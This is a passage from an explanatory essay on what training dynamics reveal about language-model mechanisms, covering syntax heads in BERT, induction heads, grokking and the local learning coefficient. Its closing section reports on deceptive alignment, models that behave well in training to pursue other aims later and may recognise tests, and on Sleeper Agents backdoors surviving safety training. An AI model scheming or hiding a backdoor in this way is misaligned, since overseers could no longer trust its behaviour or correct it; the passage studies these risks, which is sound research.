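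The encoder kept training during pruning, so the remaining heads could take over functions from pruned ones. Some heads that had attended to adjacent words began to follow syntactic relations as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model needs these functions than that it needs particular heads. It also tested a translation model, and translation may require more explicit syntax than filling in hidden words.

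Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, intervened on four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects in the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, without retraining it. After "The woman by the window is", they compared the probabilities the model gave to two possible next words, "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. They scaled the result so that 1 means the model behaves as it does after "The woman is" and 0 means it behaves as it does after "The window is".

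Over 46 such sentences, the unaltered model averaged 0.94. Timkey and Linzen then forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun when processing the verb. If these heads determined which noun the model treats as the subject, the average should have fallen below 0.5, but it fell only to 0.72. Redirecting four other heads chosen at random had a larger effect in 12% of simulations. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all next words, random heads had the larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations. So the four heads probably influence the model's predictions somewhat, but the model has other ways to identify the subject.

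Timkey and Linzen suggest two explanations. The information may also exist elsewhere in the network, or the heads may be left over from a structure that mattered more during training. They could not test the second explanation because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public.

#### Two ways an ablation can mislead

Removing a head can damage a model even when the head has no net effect. Suppose a head adds 3 to some internal value on every input, and a later layer subtracts 3. If the head is removed, the later layer still subtracts 3, so the value is wrong by 3 and the model's answers may get worse. Replacing the head's output with its average would avoid the damage here, but not if the output varied from input to input and the later layer cancelled each variation. Saphra suspects this kind of entanglement in syntax heads.

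Removing a scaffold from a finished model may have no effect, because the learning that depended on it is over. The same ablation may therefore give different results at different checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes two attention heads in one layer of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, that help separate word senses, like those in the "lamb" experiment. At step 2,000, ablating both heads did much more damage to that layer's representations than ablating either alone. By the last checkpoints, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both, so the other had become almost redundant.

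Changes of this kind need not affect behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that language models learned to match verbs to their subjects within about 2,000 steps, or roughly 2% of their training. It also reports that their behaviour then stayed much the same while the mechanism behind it changed.

### No correlation across 25 seeds

If syntactic attention gives BERT its grammar, we might expect models with more of it to have better grammar. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues checked this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), using the 25 finished MultiBERTs, which differ only in their seeds. They call the tendency of heads to specialise in particular syntactic relations **syntactic attention structure**. To measure it, they choose the best head for each relation and compute the share of all links that these heads find, called the unlabelled attachment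 score (UAS).

They measured grammar with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. A typical pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

UAS did not correlate significantly with either the BLiMP score or the loss. The paper gives *R*² values of −317 and −2,821 for the two relationships. A squared correlation cannot be negative, so these values do not measure the strength of the correlations, and the finding depends on the scatter of the 25 points. With 25 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a weaker one could easily have been missed.

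Even if the true correlation were zero, the structure could still be necessary. Suppose a model needs a UAS of at least 0.3 to learn grammar and gains nothing from a higher one. If all 25 seeds end above 0.3, UAS and grammar will be unrelated among them, yet preventing the structure from forming would still harm grammar learning. Saphra similarly says that random variation may not change the structure enough to affect behaviour. Testing whether the structure is necessary therefore requires models with far less of it than any ordinary seed produces.

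### Watching the structure form

Chen and colleagues therefore trained BERT themselves, with three seeds, and saved checkpoints along the way. To locate sudden changes, they looked for the step *t* at which a score *g* speeds up most:

[*g*(*t* + Δ) − *g*(*t*)] − [*g*(*t*) − *g*(*t* − Δ)]

If the score is 0.10 at step 15,000, 0.12 at step 20,000 and 0.40 at step 25,000, this quantity at step 20,000 is the later rise minus the earlier one, 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26. The onset is the step where this quantity is largest.

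In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS rose sharply at the beginning of this drop, which Chen and colleagues call the structure onset, and then levelled off. Immediately afterwards, while the loss was still falling, the BLiMP score began to rise sharply. They call this point the capabilities onset. Both jumps remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures.

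The five MultiBERTs with intermediate checkpoints are consistent with this account but can't confirm the order, because both scores had already risen by the 20,000-step checkpoint. The order is also weak evidence that the grammar depends on the syntax heads. Most of BERT's scores on other language tasks improved at the structure onset too, so some broader change could have produced the syntax heads first and the grammar shortly after.

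### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To test for dependence, Chen and colleagues changed the training objective. For an input text *x* with words *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the new loss was

*L*(*x*) = *L*_MLM(*x*) + λ Σ_*i* Σ_(*x_j* in *D*(*x_i*)) γ(*x_i*, *x_j*)

*L*_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss for predicting hidden words, and *D*(*x_i*) is the set of words whose parent in the syntax tree is *x_i*. An automatic parser supplied the trees. The term γ measures the strongest attention between two linked words:

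γ(*x_i*, *x_j*) = max α_*ij* + max α_*ji*

Here α_*ij* is the attention weight from word *i* to word *j*, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. If the strongest attention from "ugly" to "nests" is 0.8 and the strongest in the other direction is 0.6, γ is 1.4. With λ = 0.001, that pair adds 0.0014 to the loss, and 400 such pairs add 0.56. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. Because of the maximum, moving the pattern to another head doesn't reduce the penalty, though spreading weak attention over many heads could.

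The researchers trained three seeds in each condition. The table gives the averages after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Training | Loss (100,000 / 300,000 steps) | Grammar, BLiMP | Understanding, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.77 / 1.55 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 / 2.17 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.63 |
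| Structure suppressed | 2.02 / 1.76 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.73 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 / 1.55 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.75 |

When the penalty suppressed the structure throughout training, neither UAS nor the BLiMP score made its usual jump, and the model remained worse at grammar. Promoting the structure made both jumps come earlier. This is valuable evidence because disruption to training from the penalty would not explain why promoting the structure helps the model learn grammar sooner.

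However, promotion barely changed the final grammar score, and it made the loss and the GLUE score much worse. This is consistent with a threshold, where BERT needs some syntactic attention for grammar, but more of it takes attention away from other things that help predict words. In the promoted runs, the grammar score began to rise sharply before UAS had levelled off, which also suggests that a moderate amount of syntactic attention is enough.

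Promoting an attention pattern can help much more when the task requires nothing else. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes small Transformers trained on artificial tasks for which the researchers knew the correct pattern. In one setting, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps but learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers biased every head towards that pattern.

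#### A competing strategy

In the suppressed runs, the loss began to fall sharply at around step 6,000, well before it did in the baseline. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with another strategy for predicting words, and that BERT learns this other strategy sooner when the penalty suppresses syntactic attention. They call the start of this fall in loss the alternative strategy onset. The strategy seems to rely on more distant context, because the suppressed models attended less to nearby words and got better at predicting a hidden word from long stretches of text before they improved on short ones.

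The researchers then tried lifting the penalty at different times. After a brief suppression, the jump in UAS came sooner and was larger than in the baseline, but after a long suppression it never came. Models did worst when the penalty ended during the alternative strategy's own transition, with higher loss and lower grammar and GLUE scores than when it ended before or after that transition.

### The grid for syntactic attention

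Saphra co-authored the BERT study and wrote her essay partly to present it, so results from another group are useful. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) applied a similar penalty to two-layer versions of GPT-2, with λ at 0.001 and 0.01. The stronger penalty kept UAS near zero throughout training. From the point where UAS normally jumps, grammar was best in the unpenalised model and worst in the model with the stronger penalty.

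Their work also offers some correlational evidence from training, the one kind of evidence that Saphra's essay does not give for syntax. In their GPT-2 models, UAS jumped at roughly 32 to 64 million words or word pieces of text, and BLiMP scores began to rise at about 64 million. In the Pythia models, both changes came at around 512 million or soon after. Grammar improved later in the family where the structure formed later. But these are only two families, and they differ in size and in how much text they process per step.

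| Evidence | From finished models | From training |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Clark and colleagues found heads that follow particular syntactic relations | Chen and colleagues saw syntactic attention jump just before grammar |
| Correlational | Chen and colleagues found no link with grammar across 25 seeds | Aoyama and Wilcox found that both jumps come later in one model family than in another |
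| Causal | Voita and colleagues found that syntactic heads survive pruning longest; Timkey and Linzen redirected such heads with a modest effect | Chen and colleagues and Aoyama and Wilcox lowered grammar scores by suppressing the structure |

Most research on syntax in language models examines finished models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, classified 140 studies of internal mechanisms and found that a clear majority analyzed models after training, although a fair number followed a model's development.

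Only the causal evidence from training bears directly on whether a model needs something in order to learn. Chen and colleagues conclude from this evidence that models need syntactic attention to develop grammatical ability. Their conclusion depends on what their penalty removed and how much grammatical ability remained.

### Does the penalty remove only syntax?

Words linked in a syntax tree are often next to each other. In Clark and colleagues' data, always choosing the next word finds the right partner for 51.7% of determiners, such as "the". Penalising attention between syntactic partners therefore also penalises attention to neighbouring words, and the suppressed models did attend less to their neighbours. They may have lost grammatical ability because they used less local context in general.

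The brief suppression adds to this suspicion because it changed later training even though it ended at step 3,000, long before syntax heads normally appear at around step 20,000. The penalty must have acted on something that was already there, perhaps an early tendency to attend to nearby words.

Chen and colleagues accept that their penalty may affect something else entangled with the structure. They reply that it targets syntax closely, and that the jump in grammatical ability always followed the jump in syntactic attention, even when they changed the timing of the attention jump. But if both jumps depend on local attention, changing when local attention develops would move both. Aoyama and Wilcox's replication has the same weakness because it uses the same kind of penalty.

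As with class-selective neurons, a control penalty could distinguish between the explanations. For every syntactic pair, the control would penalise attention between two unrelated words the same distance apart, with the same total penalty. If this harmed the model's grammar much less than penalising syntactic attention did, the case for syntactic attention would be far stronger.

### How much grammar survives

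The suppressed models kept some grammatical ability. Chance on BLiMP is 0.5, and at 100,000 steps the baseline was 0.24 above chance while the suppressed models were 0.17 above it, about 70% as much. At 300,000 steps they were just under half as far above chance as the baseline. BERT therefore doesn't need the structure to gain some grammatical ability, but may need it to reach its usual level. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it lost.

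Those substitutes work better for GLUE than for grammar. Between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, the suppressed models' GLUE score rose from 0.69 to 0.73, almost the baseline's level, while their grammar score fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The remaining grammar gap at 300,000 steps is 0.13, but its size is uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.07 over three seeds per condition. The researchers had planned for a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000 because some runs later became numerically unstable, so suppressed models could still learn full grammar more slowly.

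The evidence that brief suppression helps is weaker. At 100,000 steps, its loss was 1.75, only slightly below the baseline's 1.77, and at 300,000 steps both were 1.55. The researchers also chose 3,000 steps from several durations because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate a gain. Brief suppression may speed up training, but there is no good evidence that it produces a better final model.

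These runs don't show whether BERT still uses its syntax heads after it has learned grammar, because Chen and colleagues applied the penalty from the first step in every suppressed model and varied only when it ended. Starting the penalty at step 50,000, after both jumps, could test this, much as Ranadive and colleagues delayed theirs for class-selective neurons. If grammatical performance held steady while syntactic attention disappeared, the finished model would not need the structure, even if it had needed it to learn. A lasting fall in performance would suggest that the model still relied on the structure and could not replace it. If performance fell and then recovered, the model had probably been using the structure but could learn a substitute.

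## How explanations drawn from training can also mislead

In BERT, syntactic attention rose just before grammar improved, but researchers had to intervene on the model to test whether the improvement depended on that attention. Researchers who follow a model through training can still end up with a plausible but untested explanation. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, are a good example because several groups have tested and revised the first account of them.

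### What induction heads do

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a text contains "The Dursleys" and later "The Durs", an induction head attends to the "leys" that followed the earlier "Durs" and makes "leys" more likely as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each position. The induction head can then attend to a position whose preceding token matches the current one.

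Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use the text in its input without any change to its weights. They measured this ability with a simple score:

in-context learning score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

If the loss is 2.6 late in the text and 3.0 early on, the score is −0.4. The model then typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on.

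The team analysed 34 Transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, the benefit of the extra context rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads together, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

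Individual predictions changed as one would expect. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name was repeated, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

A researcher with only the finished models could have found the induction heads. In small attention-only models, the researcher could also have used ablation to show that nearly all in-context learning depended on those heads. But the researcher could not have learned from the final checkpoint that the heads and in-context learning arose during the same short period of training.

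### Two changes with a common cause

Induction heads and in-context learning emerged together in so many models that chance is a poor explanation, but the two could still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point in training how to combine layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms for using context. Some later writers were less careful. The 2024 survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* reports that induction heads are assumed to be critical to in-context learning because the two occur together, although it also cites experiments that manipulated the heads.

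To test for a common cause, researchers can change when induction heads are able to form and see whether in-context learning moves with them. Olsson and colleagues did this by altering the keys, the vectors that an attention head compares with the current token to decide where to attend. In the altered models, the key at position *j* is a mixture:

new *k_j* = *s* · *k_j* + (1 − *s*) · *k_(j−1)*

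Each head learns its own value of *s* between 0 and 1. When *s* is close to 0, the key at each position describes the preceding token, so the head can find a match without a previous-token head.

With this "smeared key", one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they had not done without it, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. Learning to combine layers cannot explain the improvement in a model with only one layer. However, the intervention is not perfectly specific to induction, because it gives every head information about the preceding token, which other mechanisms could also use.

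Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly increased in-context learning. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they acknowledge that larger models may have additional mechanisms or change mechanism later in training.

### Jumps that come from the metric

A change can also look sudden because of how researchers score the model. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*^10. As *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, that chance goes from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. A graph of whole-answer accuracy would show an ability appearing almost suddenly, even though per-token accuracy had improved steadily.

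Schaeffer and co-authors argued in 2023 that the "emergent abilities" earlier researchers had reported in large models were artefacts of this kind. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that this explains some reported cases but not all. They cite several later studies that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, losses on individual examples and internal representations during single training runs.

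Averages can cause the opposite error by hiding abrupt changes. If a model learns a hundred skills abruptly, each at a different time, its average loss may fall smoothly. Barez and colleagues report that Kangaslahti and co-authors (2026) grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways during training. Some groups corresponded to concepts that the model learned abruptly, with no matching event in the overall loss curve. A jump is therefore worth checking with a continuous metric, and a smooth curve is worth breaking down into individual examples.

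The in-context learning score passes the first check. It is based on losses, which are continuous, and Olsson and colleagues found the same pattern with other token positions. The flat part of the curve after the jump is harder to interpret. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, and improving on a lower loss by the same 0.4 is probably harder. New mechanisms could therefore be contributing while the score stays the same.

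#### Two measures of in-context learning

"In-context learning" often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is more specific than what the score measures. After ten pairs of words and their opposites, for instance, a model should complete "hot" with "cold". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this few-shot ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task as a whole.

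To find function-vector heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then insert this average into a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled, so the examples no longer show the task. If the correct answer becomes more probable, the head's output must contain some information about the task.

Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap little, but heads that score highly as one type also tend to score fairly highly as the other. Removing induction heads can therefore remove part of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered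 accuracy severely.

Measuring the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens gave a different result. By this metric, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. A researcher who studied only a large finished model could conclude that induction heads are central to in-context learning or almost irrelevant to it, depending on the metric. Earlier checkpoints don't resolve this disagreement, because the two metrics measure different abilities.

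### Measures built from the finished mechanism

Researchers often follow a mechanism through training by first studying it in the finished network. They then define a measure of how complete it is, called a progress measure, and calculate it for earlier checkpoints. The best-known example comes from **grokking**, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only after much more training.

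Nanda and co-authors (2023) studied grokking in modular addition, which works like a clock: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Numbers on a clock correspond to angles, and the trigonometric identity

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* · cos *b* − sin *a* · sin *b*

turns the addition of two angles into multiplications. The finished network used identities of this kind. Barez and colleagues report that progress measures based on this algorithm rose gradually while test accuracy was still near chance. Accuracy jumped when the network completed the new mechanism and then removed what was left of its memorised solution.

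The progress measures showed that the memorised solution and the trigonometric algorithm had coexisted in the network. Someone who examined only a checkpoint from the long plateau would probably have concluded that the network memorised its answers, while someone who examined the final checkpoint would have found the algorithm and no sign that the network had ever worked differently.

A backward-looking measure, designed to fit the final checkpoint, tracks only mechanisms that survive to the end of training, so it misses any that the network abandoned along the way. This design also guarantees that the measure will rise to a high value by the final checkpoint, so only the timing and shape of the rise are informative. Even these do not show whether the mechanism's growth drove the rest of training.

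#### Clamping

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) compared progress measures with direct interventions during training. They trained two-layer Transformers on short sequences. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The network had to give that character's label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to read them from the context. At first it guessed between the two labels. Its accuracy then jumped from about 50% to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

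The finished network had eight heads in its second layer. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other hardly affected it. But the strongest head could solve 98% of cases without the others, and the others together did about as well without it, so the removal results alone could have misled a researcher into thinking that no single head was important. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one active second-layer head. These all learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for it.

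To find out why the jump was sudden, the researchers forced part of the network to behave perfectly from the start of training and watched the rest learn, a method they call **clamping**. When they clamped a previous-token head's attention pattern, the jump remained similar. When they clamped everything the first layer had to do, it became much sharper. When they clamped the whole matching operation, the learning curve for copying the label to the output was smooth. These and further experiments led them to identify three interacting parts: storing the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the label.

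A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how gradual learning in several parts can produce a jump. Three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* must multiply to 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². Gradient descent raises *a* at a rate proportional to (1 − *abc*) · *bc*. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this expression is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are instead clamped at 1, it is 0.9, so *a* rises 90 times as fast. In ordinary training, each number therefore grows slowly until the others have grown, and then all three rise quickly together.

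A progress measure for *a* would show a jump, even though the model would learn *a* without a delay if the other two were already in place. Singh and colleagues found the same thing in their Transformer. A progress measure for copying rose abruptly in ordinary training, but clamping showed that the network could learn copying smoothly, so the abrupt rise reflected the delay in the other parts.

Clamping also explained why the timing of the jump changed. More kinds of characters made matching harder to learn, and more labels made copying harder to learn. Both delayed the jump, so its timing alone would not have shown which part was responsible.

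These results are limited because a clamped network is trained differently from an ordinary one, and some clamps change more than intended. For example, the clamp on the first layer also separated signals that are normally mixed, which made the task slightly easier. The experiments also used tiny networks, and nobody has shown that the same three parts determine when induction heads form in a large language model.

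### Gaps between checkpoints

Even a good measure can miss changes that happen between checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 points in time for their large models, in which the transition took perhaps 1% to 2% of training. If 15 checkpoints were evenly spaced, they would be about 7% of training apart, and nobody could tell which of two changes in the same interval came first. Saving more checkpoints around the transition would help, but researchers can do this only if they control the training run or can repeat it.

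It can also be unclear whether features at two checkpoints are the same. Barez and colleagues explain that a network may represent the same information in different directions at different times. If a feature lies along (1, 0) at one checkpoint and (0, 1) at the next, a probe that reads only the first coordinate would show the feature disappearing, even though it is as strong as before.

In 2024, Singh and colleagues showed how much such directions can vary between seeds. They took fully trained first layers from three networks and trained a new second layer on top of each. All three first layers stored the information that induction needs. The new second layer learned much faster when it had the same seed as the first layer, because its starting weights were better suited to reading that information.

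#### Heads that change their function

Attention heads avoid part of this problem because each head keeps its place in the network throughout training. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight intermediate checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had been strong induction heads earlier, but no head changed in the other direction.

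A study of the finished models would have found two largely separate types of head, with no sign that many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads. That history suggests a more interesting explanation, that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. They would then be a scaffold, in the terms used for syntactic attention. But the history also fits another account that Yin and Steinhardt consider. The function-vector heads may combine induction with a second mechanism, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied.

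Yin and Steinhardt find the stepping-stone account more plausible, partly because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy. However, the account does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt note that removing induction heads during training would test the account further.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that could help test whether induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. The method ignores the loss on every token that the model could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. This applied to 31.7% of the training tokens and reduced the incentive to form induction heads. If function-vector heads still developed normally in models with few or no induction heads, the stepping-stone account would be in doubt.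 The comparison would also need a control that ignores the loss on an equal number of other tokens, since a model may learn less when fewer tokens contribute to the loss. Training with several seeds would help too, because the paper's main results come from one seed per condition.

#### Training that stops too soon

As in the question-formation experiments, conclusions can depend on when training stops. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used a task similar to the one with handwritten characters, except that each character kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore answer correctly either by reading the label from the context or by memorising it in its weights. To see which strategy the network used, the researchers gave familiar characters new labels that it could learn only from the context.

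Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning appeared first and then faded, while the training loss continued to fall. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before in-context learning peaked. Someone with only the earlier study's final checkpoint could have concluded that training favours in-context learning, but the later checkpoints supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers used only two seeds and synthetic data, so the result does not show that large language models lose this ability. Penalising large weights seemed to keep in-context learning from fading.

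Earlier work described the later strategy as learning in the weights. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, refined this description after studying a two-layer network more closely. When the correct label was absent from the context, the network's accuracy barely rose above chance. The final strategy was a hybrid. The network remembered which label belonged to a character, but could reliably give the right answer only if that label also appeared somewhere in the context.

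The researchers swapped the labels of two familiar characters to see which strategy was stronger at each stage. A network that relied on the context would always give the new label, and one that used the hybrid strategy would always give the old one. The network's answers shifted from the new labels to the old ones during training.

They then swapped weights between checkpoints, which does not require matching individual features. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost exactly as before, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at some checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing. The shift between strategies therefore came from the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The induction heads in the second layer stayed and became part of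 the hybrid strategy.

The final two-layer network depended heavily on its first layer, even though a one-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy. Its accuracy fell from 98.7% to less than 60% when the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to either the second layer's keys or the content that layer copied. A researcher who saw only the final checkpoint might conclude that the strategy requires two layers. The checkpoints from training suggest that the network kept relying on its first layer because it had developed the hybrid strategy and in-context learning from shared parts.

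### The local learning coefficient

Most of these studies began with a particular mechanism or ability. Researchers in developmental interpretability look for important changes without choosing the mechanism beforehand. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of the research organisation Timaeus, explains the motivation in *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A large model has billions of parameters, but if it passes through far fewer distinct stages, researchers could understand it by studying those stages.

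The programme is based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Its main tool is the **local learning coefficient**, written λ. Take a set of weights at a minimum of the loss and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

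Two small examples show what λ measures. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the low-loss region is a disc with radius √ε and area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only *w*₁² and *w*₂ ranges from −1 to 1, the region is a strip with width 2√ε and length 2, so its area is 4√ε and λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10, because changing *w*₂ never affects the loss. A lower λ indicates that the loss constrains the weights less, and the theory treats such a model as less complex.

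Researchers cannot calculate this volume exactly for a large network, so they estimate λ by sampling weights near a checkpoint. Hoogland distinguishes two kinds of transition. In one, the model becomes more complex as it learns more about the data. In the other, it moves to a simpler solution that performs equally well on the training data, as in grokking. The loss curve may not show this second kind, but a fall in λ could.

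Barez and colleagues report that Hoogland and co-authors (2025) found changes in the estimated coefficient at points in Transformer training that coincided with known developmental events. Wang and co-authors (2025) calculated versions of the coefficient for individual attention heads in a two-layer Transformer and found that heads with the same function had similar curves over training. The method also led them to a previously undescribed circuit that memorises common groups of tokens, even when other tokens come between them. Unlike a progress measure for induction, the method did not require them to know in advance what kind of head they were looking for.

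The head-by-head method is resource-intensive, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models. The interview's host says in the introduction that Timaeus has applied its techniques to models with 7 billion parameters and found important changes in them. Daniel Murfet, the other co-founder, cautions that nobody really expects to see hundreds of clear steps in a large model's training curves. Researchers would need more sensitive measurements to separate overlapping changes.

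#### Matches found after the fact

The main criticism of this work is that researchers usually identify a transition after training has ended and then match it to an event they already know about. Such matches can easily occur by chance. Suppose a curve has ten turning points across 100 checkpoints, and a researcher counts any event within two checkpoints of one as a match. If the accepted ranges do not overlap, they cover 50 checkpoints, so an unrelated event has a 50% chance of matching.

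Wang and co-authors' discovery of a circuit is better evidence than a match of this kind, because researchers did not already know about the circuit. But it does not show that the coefficient can give advance warning. Barez and colleagues, in a wider survey of the field, write that nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition before it occurs. A fair test would require researchers to state in advance which change in the coefficient counts as a signal, what ability should follow and how soon. They would also have to report false alarms and transitions that came without a signal.

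### Predictions made in advance

Biderman and colleagues illustrate the value of such predictions with an example from Darwin. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that there must be a moth with a proboscis long enough to pollinate it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

In a comparable case, Varma and co-authors (2023) explained grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, with weight decay favouring whichever needs smaller weights to fit the data. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the generalising circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. They predicted that a network which had already generalised could go back to memorising if it continued training on a much smaller dataset, and that at intermediate dataset sizes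 some networks would generalise late and only partly. Their experiments confirmed both predictions. These results support the explanation much more strongly than a curve that fits one completed run would, but Barez and colleagues caution that studies have not shown that quantitative findings about grokking carry over to the pretraining of large language models.

Singh and colleagues also used their 2025 explanation of fading in-context learning to design a new experiment. If the ability fades because training eventually favours the hybrid strategy, it should persist when that strategy has no advantage. To remove the advantage, the researchers made the character at the end of each sequence identical to its match in the context, instead of a different drawing of the same character, and in-context learning persisted.

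Forecasts about language models have so far relied more on behaviour than on internal mechanisms. Snell and co-authors (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this effect varies with the amount of fine-tuning data, they could use small models to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. In memorisation research, a model's intermediate checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which passages it would eventually memorise. Neither result explains why the behaviour develops.

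## What misaligned models show about what training favours

AI safety researchers worry most about a model that behaves well in training for the wrong reason. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the researcher Evan Hubinger calls a model deceptively aligned if it performs well in training because it is trying to look aligned so that it can pursue another aim later. Other writers call such a model a schemer. Hubinger borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a company must choose someone to run it. A candidate who wants the company for himself will try to make the same impression as one who sincerely wants to help.

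A schemer and a sincerely aligned model behave identically in training, so Hubinger concludes that inductive bias determines which one training produces. Researchers would usually tell them apart by testing inputs on which they behave differently, but a capable schemer might recognise the test and behave well. Much of the debate therefore relies on theory and on models that researchers deliberately made misaligned.

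People draw three different claims from such models:

- **Existence:** a misaligned model can do well on its training task.
- **Persistence:** a model that is already misaligned stays misaligned under further training.
- **Reach:** ordinary training tends to produce such a model.

Building one misaligned model can show that such models are possible, and training it further tests whether the misalignment persists. How common misalignment is also depends on how often ordinary training produces it when nobody intends it. Suppose safety training fails to correct a misaligned model 95% of the time. If ordinary training makes half of all models misaligned, 47.5% of models are still misaligned after safety training, but if it makes one in ten thousand misaligned, only 95 in a million are, at the same failure rate.

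### A backdoor that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and co-authors trained language models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off, and then gave them safety training. Hubinger describes the results in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning stayed deceptive throughout safety training. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made this reasoning more deceptive.

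Hubinger first wrote that these results disproved the hypothesis that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. Another commenter objected that the researchers had trained the backdoor explicitly, so they had shown only that training on other behaviour doesn't make a model forget it. If a model developed deceptive reasoning by itself, as a means to some goal, different weights might produce that reasoning, and training might affect them differently. The commenter added that if a model had learned to reason in an aligned way after a cue, and kept doing so while researchers trained it to be mean in other situations, this would hardly prove that training cannot remove aligned reasoning.

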